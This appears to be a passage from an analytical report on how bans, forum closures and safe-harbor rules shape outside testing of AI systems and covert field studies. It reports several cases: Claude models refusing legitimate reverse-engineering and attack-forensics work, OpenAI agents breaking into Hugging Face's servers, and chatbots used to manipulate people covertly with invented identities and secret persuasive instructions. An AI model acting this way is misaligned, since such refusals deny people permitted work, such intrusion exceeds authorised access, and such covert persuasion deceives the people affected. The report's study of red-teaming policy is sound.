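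Marcus and Southen write in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that Midjourney "apparently sought to suppress our findings". The timing fits that reading, but Southen ran the tests and posted the results on the same day, so Midjourney could have been reacting only to his prompts. Other users reproduced the finding within two days, and knowing whether Midjourney banned them too would help clarify its motive.

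Southen opened a new account and reported more results from it, and Midjourney banned that account as well. In two weeks, he and Marcus found hundreds of recognizable film and game characters, many of them from prompts that named neither the character nor the film. They published the work in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. In the article, they disclosed two additional accounts, both banned without a refund. This matches Southen's account to VentureBeat of three bans that cost him nearly $300.

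Southen therefore continued to share his findings publicly after the ban. But he became more secretive about his access to Midjourney, because each new account could last only until the company connected it with him.

Losing $300 was also a small penalty for someone in his position. An artist who thinks a company has copied other artists' work gains little by keeping the proof secret.

Midjourney responded just before Christmas by adding a ban to its terms of service on using the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, with penalties that included legal action and permanent exclusion. Marcus and Southen thought the new wording could discourage red teaming, and they urged people to consider other image generators. They found similar copying in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but they tested it to see how widespread the problem was, not as a substitute for Midjourney.

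Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended researchers, and they called Midjourney the "most prolific" of the four. Their paper gives too little detail about the other cases to show whether Southen's persistence was typical.

### A closed forum and new terms at X

In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a jailbreak-sharing forum with more than 229,000 users. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported the closure within hours. Reddit's notice cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. One user said the forum received no warning.

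This sanction applied to a meeting place, so it affected all members regardless of what they had done. Some presumably wanted to understand the models' weaknesses, while others wanted material that the companies forbid. Reddit users mostly go by pseudonyms, but these members had posted their findings publicly, where staff at the companies whose models they attacked could read them.

PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord chat servers were filling up with former members and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms. It named no server, gave no numbers and quoted nobody who had moved. An article written on the day of the closure also couldn't show where people settled. The membership figure doesn't help much, since people can join a forum and never test anything. Finding out where the testers went would require comparing activity on other sites before and after the closure,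 and estimating how many members stopped testing.

If many of the testers did go to Discord, their findings probably became harder for outsiders to see, because people generally have to join a server to read it. A company that used to read the forum would then learn about fewer tests, even if the same people kept running the same ones.

The same month, X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced terms that would take effect on 15 January 2026. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, noticed that the terms prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls. Violators could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb saw the closure and the new terms as part of what looked like a coordinated effort by the platforms. It gave no evidence beyond their close timing, and X attributed its changes to its evolving business and new legal requirements.

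People who test Grok on X must accept X's terms, because SpaceXSI, which makes the chatbot, excludes Grok on X from its own. Someone who attacks Grok there could lose the account they use to publish the results, along with their followers. For a tester known only by a pseudonym on X, that could be a far greater loss than a chatbot subscription. PiunikaWeb's article appeared before the terms took effect, so it shows what testers stood to lose but not how any of them responded.

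### The Codex bans of October 2026

The most recent bans affected people using AI to examine other companies' products. In mid-October 2026, a free tool called Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) became very popular. It lets an AI agent figure out how a program works without its source code. People used it with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

*‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026) described owners who removed advertisements from baby monitors and revived exercise mirrors that no longer worked. One person replaced the software on their parents' television in an afternoon. Another, who claimed to make guitar pedals, reported decompiling three competitors' products in 72 hours. An AI company would see similar requests from an owner repairing a device and from a business copying a rival's product.

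These people were testing televisions and other gadgets, not red-teaming Codex, so their discoveries gave OpenAI no embarrassing fault of its own to conceal. The episode shows how people react when they lose a tool they need for testing, but not whether OpenAI punishes people who criticize its models.

The earliest reported ban dates from 12 October, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). A Chinese-speaking user said OpenAI had closed a four-year-old account after they tried REA with Codex.

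The best-known case concerned a security researcher who posts on X as log4j (unrelated to the Log4j software) and had published an analysis of a 2025 Samsung television. *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) reported the claim that the televisions also capture screenshots for advertising. On 23 October, two days after publishing the analysis, log4j announced that OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse". The ban cost the researcher about $500. The researcher said the work involved only local reverse engineering, not using OpenAI to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

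Others then described milder sanctions. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that people had received warnings or account restrictions after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. One developer said on 2 November that they were warned after a security review of code they had written.

On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied to the complaints on X. He called the blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed the difficulty of deciding where to draw the line. He added that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex" and that a fix was coming.

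OpenAI restored log4j's account on 3 November, 11 days after the ban. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an email in which OpenAI apologized and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the researcher's access. The email mentioned neither reverse engineering nor a change in policy. 凤凰网 overstated an apology to one customer and a post by one engineer when it presented the outcome as official approval for reverse engineering that isn't used in an attack. Cornelißen found no official statement or policy change by 11 November, and OpenAI's documentation continued to warn that legitimate security work "can still trigger a safeguard".

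OpenAI also hadn't said how many accounts it had banned or whether the other users would get theirs back. A recruiter of security staff, who posted on the company's forum under the title *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, had less success than log4j. The recruiter blamed the ban on having pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another. The only evidence for this is the recruiter's own description, and the two cases differ in several ways. Still, the contrast suggests that public attention can help a banned user, which would be a reason to stay visible after a ban.

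Visibility may have made little difference before the sanction. 凤凰网 implied that log4j's publicity had attracted trouble, but also reported that the work had set off OpenAI's automated controls. Gogineni's explanation also suggests that visibility mattered little. If the controls reacted to the requests, log4j would probably have lost the account even without telling anyone about the television.

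Users of Claude Code mostly encountered refusals. Cornelißen cites complaints since September about refusals during work on a network driver for the user's own 3D printer and on an old video game. Anthropic's documentation describes the switch to an older model as expected behavior in security work, "not an account flag". As of 10 November, the reported account bans involved only Codex. A refusal interrupts the work, but the user keeps the account, and the older model may still finish the job. A refusal isn't a sanction in the same sense as a ban, though it can have some of the same effects.

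### Moving to a local model

Matt Brown, a security researcher who tests devices for a living, said in an interview relayed by VPNLab.io that he was buying hardware to run models himself because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had recently used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor.

GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns during training) and run it on their own equipment. Brown described blocks on reverse engineering requests, but the article doesn't report that he was banned. He objected that the rules were unpredictable, and restoring log4j's account doesn't make them more predictable.

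Brown stopped using the companies' models for some of his work, but he did not hide what he was doing. He gave a journalist his name, the model he used and an example of what he found. The biology platform, by contrast, disguised its location from Anthropic.

Hugging Face did something similar after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to 凤凰网, its investigators first tried Claude models, which often refused because they treated the analysis of an attack as an attack. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the intruders. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company, so the investigators might have preferred a local model even without the refusals.

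Open weights make such a move easier because someone who has downloaded a model has no account to suspend, and the model stays the same until its user replaces it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had already listed continual access to an unchanging model among researchers' needs, because a result is hard to reproduce if the company alters the system. They also wanted access to a model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give to users of hosted models. When a hosted service refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked it, but someone who runs the whole system can check.

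The legal risks remain. Cornelißen points out that licenses and copyright law determine whether a researcher may take a device's software apart, whichever model they use. The manufacturer can still object to what the researcher publishes. Open-weight models also have their own licenses. Llama 2's, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, and Southen's findings were useful for a similar purpose.

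Local models also cost money and take skill to run. Koebler worried that reverse engineering would become less accessible to the people who could benefit from it most. A professional like Brown can justify the expense, but someone who wants to remove advertisements from one television may give up. If so, the bans and refusals would move this work elsewhere and leave it to a smaller, more expert group.

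The earlier worked model can include this choice. Suppose a test on a local model is worth as much as the same test on a hosted one and carries no risk of a sanction, but the extra equipment and effort lower the payoff by c. Testing openly on a local model then yields 6 − c for both types of tester. When the sanction for testing on the hosted model is 15, the academic would otherwise stop and get 0, so the academic moves to a local model if c is below 6. The privately motivated tester would otherwise hide and get 2.5, so that tester moves if c is below 3.5. If c is 3, everyone tests openly on local models, but if c is 5, only the academics move and the privately motivated testers stay hidden. Lowering c can therefore reduce hidden testing, because people with no account to lose don't need to hide from the AI company.

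The assumption that the local test is worth as much holds fairly well for Brown, because the gas monitor is the same whichever capable model helps examine it. It fails for someone like Southen, because no downloaded model could have shown what Midjourney's own product did. The Codex episode therefore probably makes displacement look easier than it would be for most red teamers.

### What the host no longer sees

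When people move their work to a local model, the company that hosts the original one can no longer see what they are trying to do. OpenAI's threat reports show how much it can learn from seeing this activity. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned for developing malware. OpenAI could compare the accounts' activity with an outside security firm's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

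In another case, OpenAI reviewed an attacker's prompts and the model's answers, and concluded that the model had either refused or offered no new capability. It then shared the attacker's malicious code with other defenders. OpenAI could not do any of this for a model running on someone's own computer.

Blocked requests from legitimate users like Brown could show OpenAI where its filters make mistakes, even though the company would not have learned much about its own models from his gas monitor. OpenAI asks users to report false alarms so it can find these mistakes, but customers who have left won't send those reports.

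Their departure can make a bad filter look better. Suppose a filter flags 100 accounts for reverse engineering, of which 80 belong to harmless owners and 20 to criminals. If 60 of the harmless owners switch to local models and everyone else carries on as before, the filter will then flag 20 harmless owners and 20 criminals. The share of false alarms falls from 80 to 50 percent although the filter hasn't improved, so a company that looks only at its remaining users might think it has fixed the problem.

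A company loses more when a tester who leaves had been testing its hosted model, because findings about an open-weight model help the company only if its own model has the same fault.

### The cases by response

| Response | Who | What came before | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on openly | Southen | Three bans by Midjourney | Detailed, from Southen and Marcus |
| Protested in public and regained the account | log4j | Ban by OpenAI | The researcher's posts and OpenAI's email |
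| Moved to a local model | Brown | Blocked requests, no reported ban | Interview under his own name |
| Moved to a local model | Hugging Face | Refusals by Claude models | Brief account in 凤凰网 |
| Moved to other forums | Some members of the Reddit forum | Closure of the forum | One early report without figures |
| Stopped | Nobody identified | | |
| Hid the findings | Nobody identified | | |
| Unknown | The user banned on 12 October, the developer warned on 2 November and the recruiter | Bans or a warning by OpenAI | Each person's own account |

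These cases show that a ban doesn't always end a person's testing or drive it underground, and that some people move their work before anyone bans them. They can't show how common each response is. We would expect the two empty rows even if many people had stopped or hidden their testing, because reporters learn about bans mainly from people who complain in public. The surveys of security researchers have a similar gap.

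Even a visible response can have a different cause than it seems to. Koebler mentioned the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for reverse engineering games with AI, alongside the bans and refusals, but the tool's author told users that it closed because of opposition from other people who reverse engineer games by hand or with AI. VPNLab.io reports that no AI company had applied pressure. Without these accounts, the closure would have been an obvious candidate for the "stopped" row.

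OpenAI could fill in some of the missing numbers by publishing how many accounts it closes for cyber abuse, how many users appeal and how many get their accounts back. That would show how often it punishes people by mistake. An independent group would have to contact the users who stayed banned to learn what they did next, and protect them well enough that those who now test in secret could say so.

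## Field studies on people who did not know

Most of the testers described so far attacked software, so any complaint usually came from the company. A field study can also deceive people who never agreed to take part. Sanctions might push such studies underground, but they might also prevent some of them, which would be good for the people who would have been deceived. Two university teams told the public about their studies only afterwards and met strong objections.

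### AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that looked human.

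The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized ones, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. The models wrote 16 candidates for each post, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the text for harmful content before it was posted.

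| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI in the forum's style | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The AI comments did much better than the human ones, but personalizing them added almost nothing, even though profiling people without their knowledge was one of the most intrusive parts of the study. The success rates are uncertain because the team commented on 1,061 posts but could count only 478 after dropping those that were deleted. If people who weren't persuaded deleted their posts more often, the AI's success rate would look too high.

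The forum's users knew none of this. In a post to the forum, its moderators list some of the invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces a prompt in which the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent".

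According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's ethics committee received the application in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but it could not require the team to follow this advice. The draft says the committee approved the study and leaves out the advice. The moderators say the team had told the committee it would use arguments based on values, then switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

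In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators, as their ethics application required. They apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators asked the researchers to apologize publicly and not to publish. The researchers refused, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). The ethics committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it couldn't block publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

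On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Within days Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The researchers then apologized to the users, dropped the paper and permanently stopped using the data. The university said the researchers had decided this themselves. It also denied responsibility for the study. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards.

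The moderators objected to the undisclosed use of AI as well as the invented identities. "Our sub is a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI," they wrote, and they thought even a well-designed study of this kind would be unethical. They wanted the results suppressed because publication "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers". But one moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who asked first. This team hadn't asked, and had manipulated users instead of just observing them, which the moderator called "a line we cannot accept being crossed".

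### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The University of Minnesota study tested the people who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers known as maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu, a PhD student, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, wanted to know whether a hostile contributor could get them to accept a patch containing a vulnerability.

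The researchers used what they called "hypocrite commits", patches that fix a small bug but introduce a serious one. The serious bug could be a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers said they planned to warn maintainers before anyone applied a flawed patch.

University of Minnesota researchers sent five patches from two fake accounts, according to an article from the Linux news site LWN quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another was meant to contain a bug but turned out to be valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had spotted the bug.

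Three patches are too few to show whether the review process works. Even if maintainers normally accepted half of such patches, they would reject three in a row one time in eight.

The researchers didn't ask the maintainers for permission. They also didn't apply for ethics review at first because, they later explained, they hadn't considered the work to be research on humans. The university's review board later agreed. The paper appeared on 10 February 2021, according to Tom's Hardware. The heads of the computer science department say they learned the details only on 21 April. Meissner (2021) posted their statement to a security mailing list in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*.

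By then the maintainers had responded. In April they received more patches from Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher. It's FOSS's *Here's Why University of Minnesota is Getting Banned From Contributing to Linux* reports that one maintainer, Al Viro, thought a useless patch from Pakki was probably part of the same research. The team said these patches belonged to a separate project, but GamingOnLinux (2021) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, accusing the group of "sending known-buggy patches to see how the kernel community would react to them" and of continuing to experiment on developers with "nonsense patches".

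Kroah-Hartman announced that maintainers would reject patches from the university by default. He also proposed a series of 190 changes to undo many of its earlier contributions. According to a comment by tytso (2021) in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, other developers reviewed these changes one by one and kept the valid contributions. The study had used only five patches, but its aftermath took up many reviewers' time and cast doubt on work by people who had nothing to do with it.

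The researchers apologized in an open letter and withdrew the paper, which they were due to present in May. Kroah-Hartman rejected the apology. On 9 May the University of Minnesota's computer science department apologized again for the "extra work" caused by its "inappropriately designed" project (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021).

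### Deception or admission?

Other researchers could see the sanctions in these cases as punishment for deceiving people, which a team can avoid by asking first, or as punishment for admitting it, which a team can avoid by saying nothing.

The moderators and the maintainers both complained of deception, objecting that researchers had experimented on them without permission. Reddit also acted against the deception before anyone admitted it. When the Zurich team contacted the moderators, it listed accounts that Reddit had already removed for breaking its terms of service. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the team's accounts before the disclosure. Reddit had an interest in saying so, but the team's own list confirms that Reddit had caught some of them.

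Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts, if it could detect them. The list partly answers this, since it shows that Reddit banned some accounts without waiting, but 13 were still active when the moderators went public in late April. Spotting a fake account also doesn't reveal who runs it, and Reddit says it didn't know about the experiment.

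Before the disclosure, the Zurich team had lost only some throwaway accounts. The warning, the legal demands and the loss of the paper all came after it told the moderators what it had done. The sanctions were for the deception, but the admission made them possible, because Reddit can't send legal demands to a team it doesn't know exists.

Some sanctions were still avoidable after the admission. The moderators went public more than a month later, after the researchers had refused to apologize to the users or give up publication. An earlier apology might have led to a milder outcome.

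Maintainers banned the University of Minnesota ten weeks after the paper appeared, when they believed the deception was continuing. If they had wanted only to punish the admission, they could have banned the university in February, when the paper came out. But the paper had also made them suspicious of anyone from Minnesota. The ban was a poor defense against a repeat of the study, which had used fake accounts, and it mainly affected people who contributed openly from the university.

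### Will other researchers now keep quiet?

A team that wants to avoid what happened to the Zurich researchers could run the same study and not disclose it. The moderators' demand that the study not be published could make this more likely, because publication is the main reason to disclose.

In the earlier worked model, the academic values a test at 2 and the credit for it at 4, and hiding the test subtracts 1. Suppose disclosing a covert study always brings a sanction of 4, while a team that hides it still has only a 10 percent chance of punishment.

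| Choice | Payoff if the study can be published | Payoff if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Run it and disclose | 2 (2 + 4 − 4) | −2 (2 − 4) |
| Run it and hide it | 0.6 (2 − 1 − 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Don't run it | 0 | 0 |

The academic discloses the study if publication is possible and hides it if not. The hidden study would also be prevented by a sanction of 15, as in the earlier model, or if the academic valued unpublished work less. At a sanction of 4, the academic runs a secret study only if it is worth more than 1.4 to them without credit, and many academics would see little point in months of work they could never publish. The moderators' approach could therefore work well against academics but badly against people who want the knowledge for private use, such as companies or political campaigns.

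No team is known to have kept a field study secret because of what happened in Zurich or Minnesota. That is weak evidence against the argument, since a successful secret study wouldn't come to light. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says that companies are probably already running many more unethical AI experiments. It gives no examples and attributes them to weak oversight, not fear of punishment. Even if the coalition is right, companies may have run such experiments before any academic got into trouble.

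The Zurich team did hide its members' names, which it gave to the moderators but asked them not to share. One member later wrote to a colleague, in a message published by The Atlantic, "We are receiving dozens of death threats." The threats explain why the researchers stayed anonymous, but not why they first asked for anonymity, since the moderators' announcement had already mentioned the request. The threats also came from members of the public, so a promise by Reddit or the university not to punish researchers wouldn't have prevented them.

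The Zurich ethics committee now plans to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. That would make some studies open from the start and prevent others. The moderators say they would have refused the Zurich study.

### Volunteers who agreed to share their data

A company may not tolerate research even if the participants consent to it. New York University's Ad Observatory project studied political advertising on Facebook through a browser extension, Ad Observer, that volunteers installed to share the ads they saw. The researchers worked under their own names, and Facebook knew about the project.

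Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent two of the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, a letter demanding that they stop using the extension and take down their results. On 3 August 2021, it disabled the accounts, apps and pages of the project and the people who ran it. Mike Clark, a product director at Facebook, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021) that the company had spent months trying to give the team access in a way that protected privacy. He accused the team of collecting data by "unauthorized means" and cited Facebook's obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

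Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports that Facebook also said the extension was built to evade its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles. If so, the team collected data on people who hadn't installed it. But Tech Policy Press points out that these people were advertisers, whose ads were public and already in Facebook's archive. According to Vincent (2021), in *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’*, Facebook's justification was called "wrong" by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had audited the extension's privacy.

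Edelson gave a different explanation in a post reproduced by Flux (2021), saying the ban came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish Facebook's motive, because the company had been objecting to the extension for at least nine months.

The Ad Observatory is a weaker example of punished deception than either of the university studies. Nobody tricked the volunteers, and Facebook didn't need an admission to find out who was responsible. But the team didn't have the company's permission. A researcher comparing the three cases could reasonably conclude that asking participants for consent is right but offers little protection from the company.

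Covert studies can also hinder researchers who work openly. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, defended the ban by citing the company's $5 billion fine over a developer who had collected user data "under the auspices of 'research.'" The fine arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on Facebook users. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says companies have used such scandals as a reason to restrict public-interest research, even though they experiment on their own users.

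### What consenting participants can show

The Zurich team rejected the usual persuasion experiments because paid participants know someone is watching. A more recent experiment obtained participants' consent but hid much of what the researchers were doing. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it.

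Before joining, participants learned how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers didn't tell them that some chatbots had secret instructions. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia found the study exempt from full review.

After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the main experiment. For eight weeks, the stealth group's chatbot briefly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, participants in one of these groups each had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

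| | Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

Stealth persuasion had little effect, partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged conversations about the economy, 40 percent of the stealth group never saw a mention of basic income. The researchers could measure this because they controlled the service and recorded the conversations. Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them.

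Consenting participants can therefore help answer the important question of how much a company could sway its users by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. In the American experiment, people knew they were talking to an AI but not what it was trying to do. The Zurich team asked a different question. The users it studied had invited people to change their minds and knew that the comments were meant to persuade them, but they didn't know that an AI had written them.

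The warning about persuasive information may have made participants more skeptical, but the openly persuasive conversation still had a large effect on people who had received it. The experiment can't show how much the warning weakened either effect, because every participant received it. Researchers could test part of this by giving different groups more or less specific warnings.

People who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and about 0.06 percent of them (3,160) were in the main experiment. They were more Democratic and more likely to vote than the invited group as a whole. They were also paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than usual. A covert study avoids the bias from payment and recruitment, though it still reaches only people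 who use a particular forum.

A private chatbot also can't reproduce a community. The Zurich draft reports that no forum user raised concerns that AI had written the comments, which matters to anyone worried about fake accounts in public debate. Testing whether people notice AI comments requires a forum where they respond to one another and the moderators have other work to do. As an alternative, the forum's moderators pointed to OpenAI's tests of its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method avoids manipulating anyone, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

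Researchers could close some of these gaps by asking a community's leaders for permission without telling every member. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), compares the moderators to a school administration, which researchers have to ask before they study the pupils. Hurst thinks researchers may sometimes skip individual consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would work and the knowledge is worth it. They must then explain the study to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought the Zurich study was probably not low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

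The same approach might have worked for Linux. A few senior maintainers could have approved the test and kept the flawed patches from reaching users, without telling the other reviewers when it would happen. Those reviewers could have consented in general terms to such tests, as Velez and colleagues' participants did, though people who expect a test may review more carefully. The senior maintainers could also have refused, as the Reddit moderators say they would have, and the researchers would then have had to change the design or leave the question unanswered.

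## Do legal protections bring more testing into the open?

If sanctions make people hide or abandon their tests, a promise not to punish them should bring some of that work into the open. A legal safe harbor protects testers who follow stated rules from lawsuits or prosecution, while a technical safe harbor protects their accounts. Companies, prosecutors and legislatures have all offered some protection, but much more often for conventional security research than for tests of AI models.

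### What each clause protects

Longpre and colleagues drafted model wording for both safe harbors in 2024. A company would offer them to anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. The research could examine any behavior of the AI system, including behavior the usage policy forbids.

| The company's promise | What it protects against | What it leaves uncovered |
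|---|---|---|
| Not to threaten or bring legal action, including claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | The company's own lawsuits and lawyers' letters | Prosecution, and lawsuits by anyone else |
| To treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws | The company's claim that the tester broke in | Systems that belong to someone else |
| To waive any terms that would forbid the research | Claims for breach of contract | Tests outside the policy, and other companies' terms |
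| To make it known that the tester acted in good faith if someone else sues | A court hearing only the other side | Legal costs, and the outcome of the case |
| To make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts, and to restore them if it does | Permanent loss of the account | Work lost while the appeal goes on |

Treating the research as authorized matters because the federal anti-hacking law depends on whether access was authorized. Prosecutors can bring charges without a company's consent, but they would struggle to prove unauthorized access if the company had authorized the research. Even so, Longpre and colleagues describe the company's promises as protecting researchers only from civil liability. They wanted governments to issue guidelines for testing illegal content and, where appropriate, provide safe harbors, though they thought these might need a statute to be certain.

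The promises also don't bind third parties. If Midjourney had made them before Southen tested its image generator, Midjourney could not have sued him over the tests, and it would have had to restore his account once it accepted that he had acted in good faith. But a film studio that objected to the copied frames could still have sued him. Midjourney would only have had to make it known that his research was in good faith, which might have helped him in court but wouldn't have covered his legal fees.

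A company would rule out legal action completely, but would promise only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. A firmer promise would be hard to keep because an automated filter can suspend a researcher before anyone has looked at the case. Another clause would forbid the company to limit research on the grounds that the findings might harm its interests. This addresses the suspicion that companies ban people for embarrassing them, but a tester would find it hard to prove why a company had acted.

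Longpre and colleagues also wanted companies to let outside organizations decide who gets access. A university or non-profit would receive its own access key, authorize its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted data on Meta's users. The proposal resembles an approval scheme, except that the company no longer chooses the individual testers. It could still choose the organizations, and Longpre and colleagues warned that the arrangement would be severely limited if companies picked only a few partners or excluded critical ones.

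In return, testers would accept the rules described earlier on staying within scope, reporting promptly and protecting other people's data. Someone who finds a fault and keeps it secret would therefore get no protection. Testers could usually publish 90 days after reporting. The listed duties don't include giving a real name, so a tester could report under a pseudonym, although they would have to connect themselves to a suspended account to get it back.

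One company's safe harbor covers only that company's systems, which is a problem when the same jailbreak works on several models. If a tester reports it to five developers and only three have a safe harbor, the other two have a reason to look for the tester. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports and rules for researchers, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. A tester could then learn one set of rules and file one report instead of five, but would be protected only if every recipient had accepted the same safe harbor.

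### What AI companies have promised

In 2024, AI companies' safe harbors mostly covered conventional security problems, such as unauthorized access to someone's account. They left out jailbreaks, hate speech, misinformation and most other faults that red teamers look for. A tester who broke into a company's server and reported it could therefore have better protection than one who got its chatbot to write racist abuse.

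After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A computer scientist studying jailbreaks would seem to qualify, but it is less clear that an artist or a nurse without a university post does "academic" research. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed their findings properly. Cohere made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

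The episode shows that researchers can get a company to change its policy by asking. But OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect academic safety research. The model wording resolves such conflicts by waiving the usage policy for protected work. Without a waiver, the tester has to guess which document the company would rely on in a dispute.

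On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard AI safe harbor that companies on its bug bounty platform can adopt. It covers tests of a model's behavior, including unintended outputs and ways around safety restrictions. HackerOne's older safe harbor, for conventional security research, applies by default to every new program on the platform, but companies have to switch on the AI version, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off. Adopting it doesn't add any systems to the list that outsiders may test, so a company could display the safe harbor badge and still leave its main model off the list.

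HackerOne holds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic both reserved for themselves in 2024. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne says they should look to accepted practice in security research. It also says a company may not withdraw protection after the event. That would matter to researchers who remember the voting app Voatz, which ended its protections after outsiders found flaws in it.

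CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies that adopt the framework also agree to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized work. The article names no company that has adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which CyberScoop describes as controlling outside research more tightly, did not respond to its request for comment.

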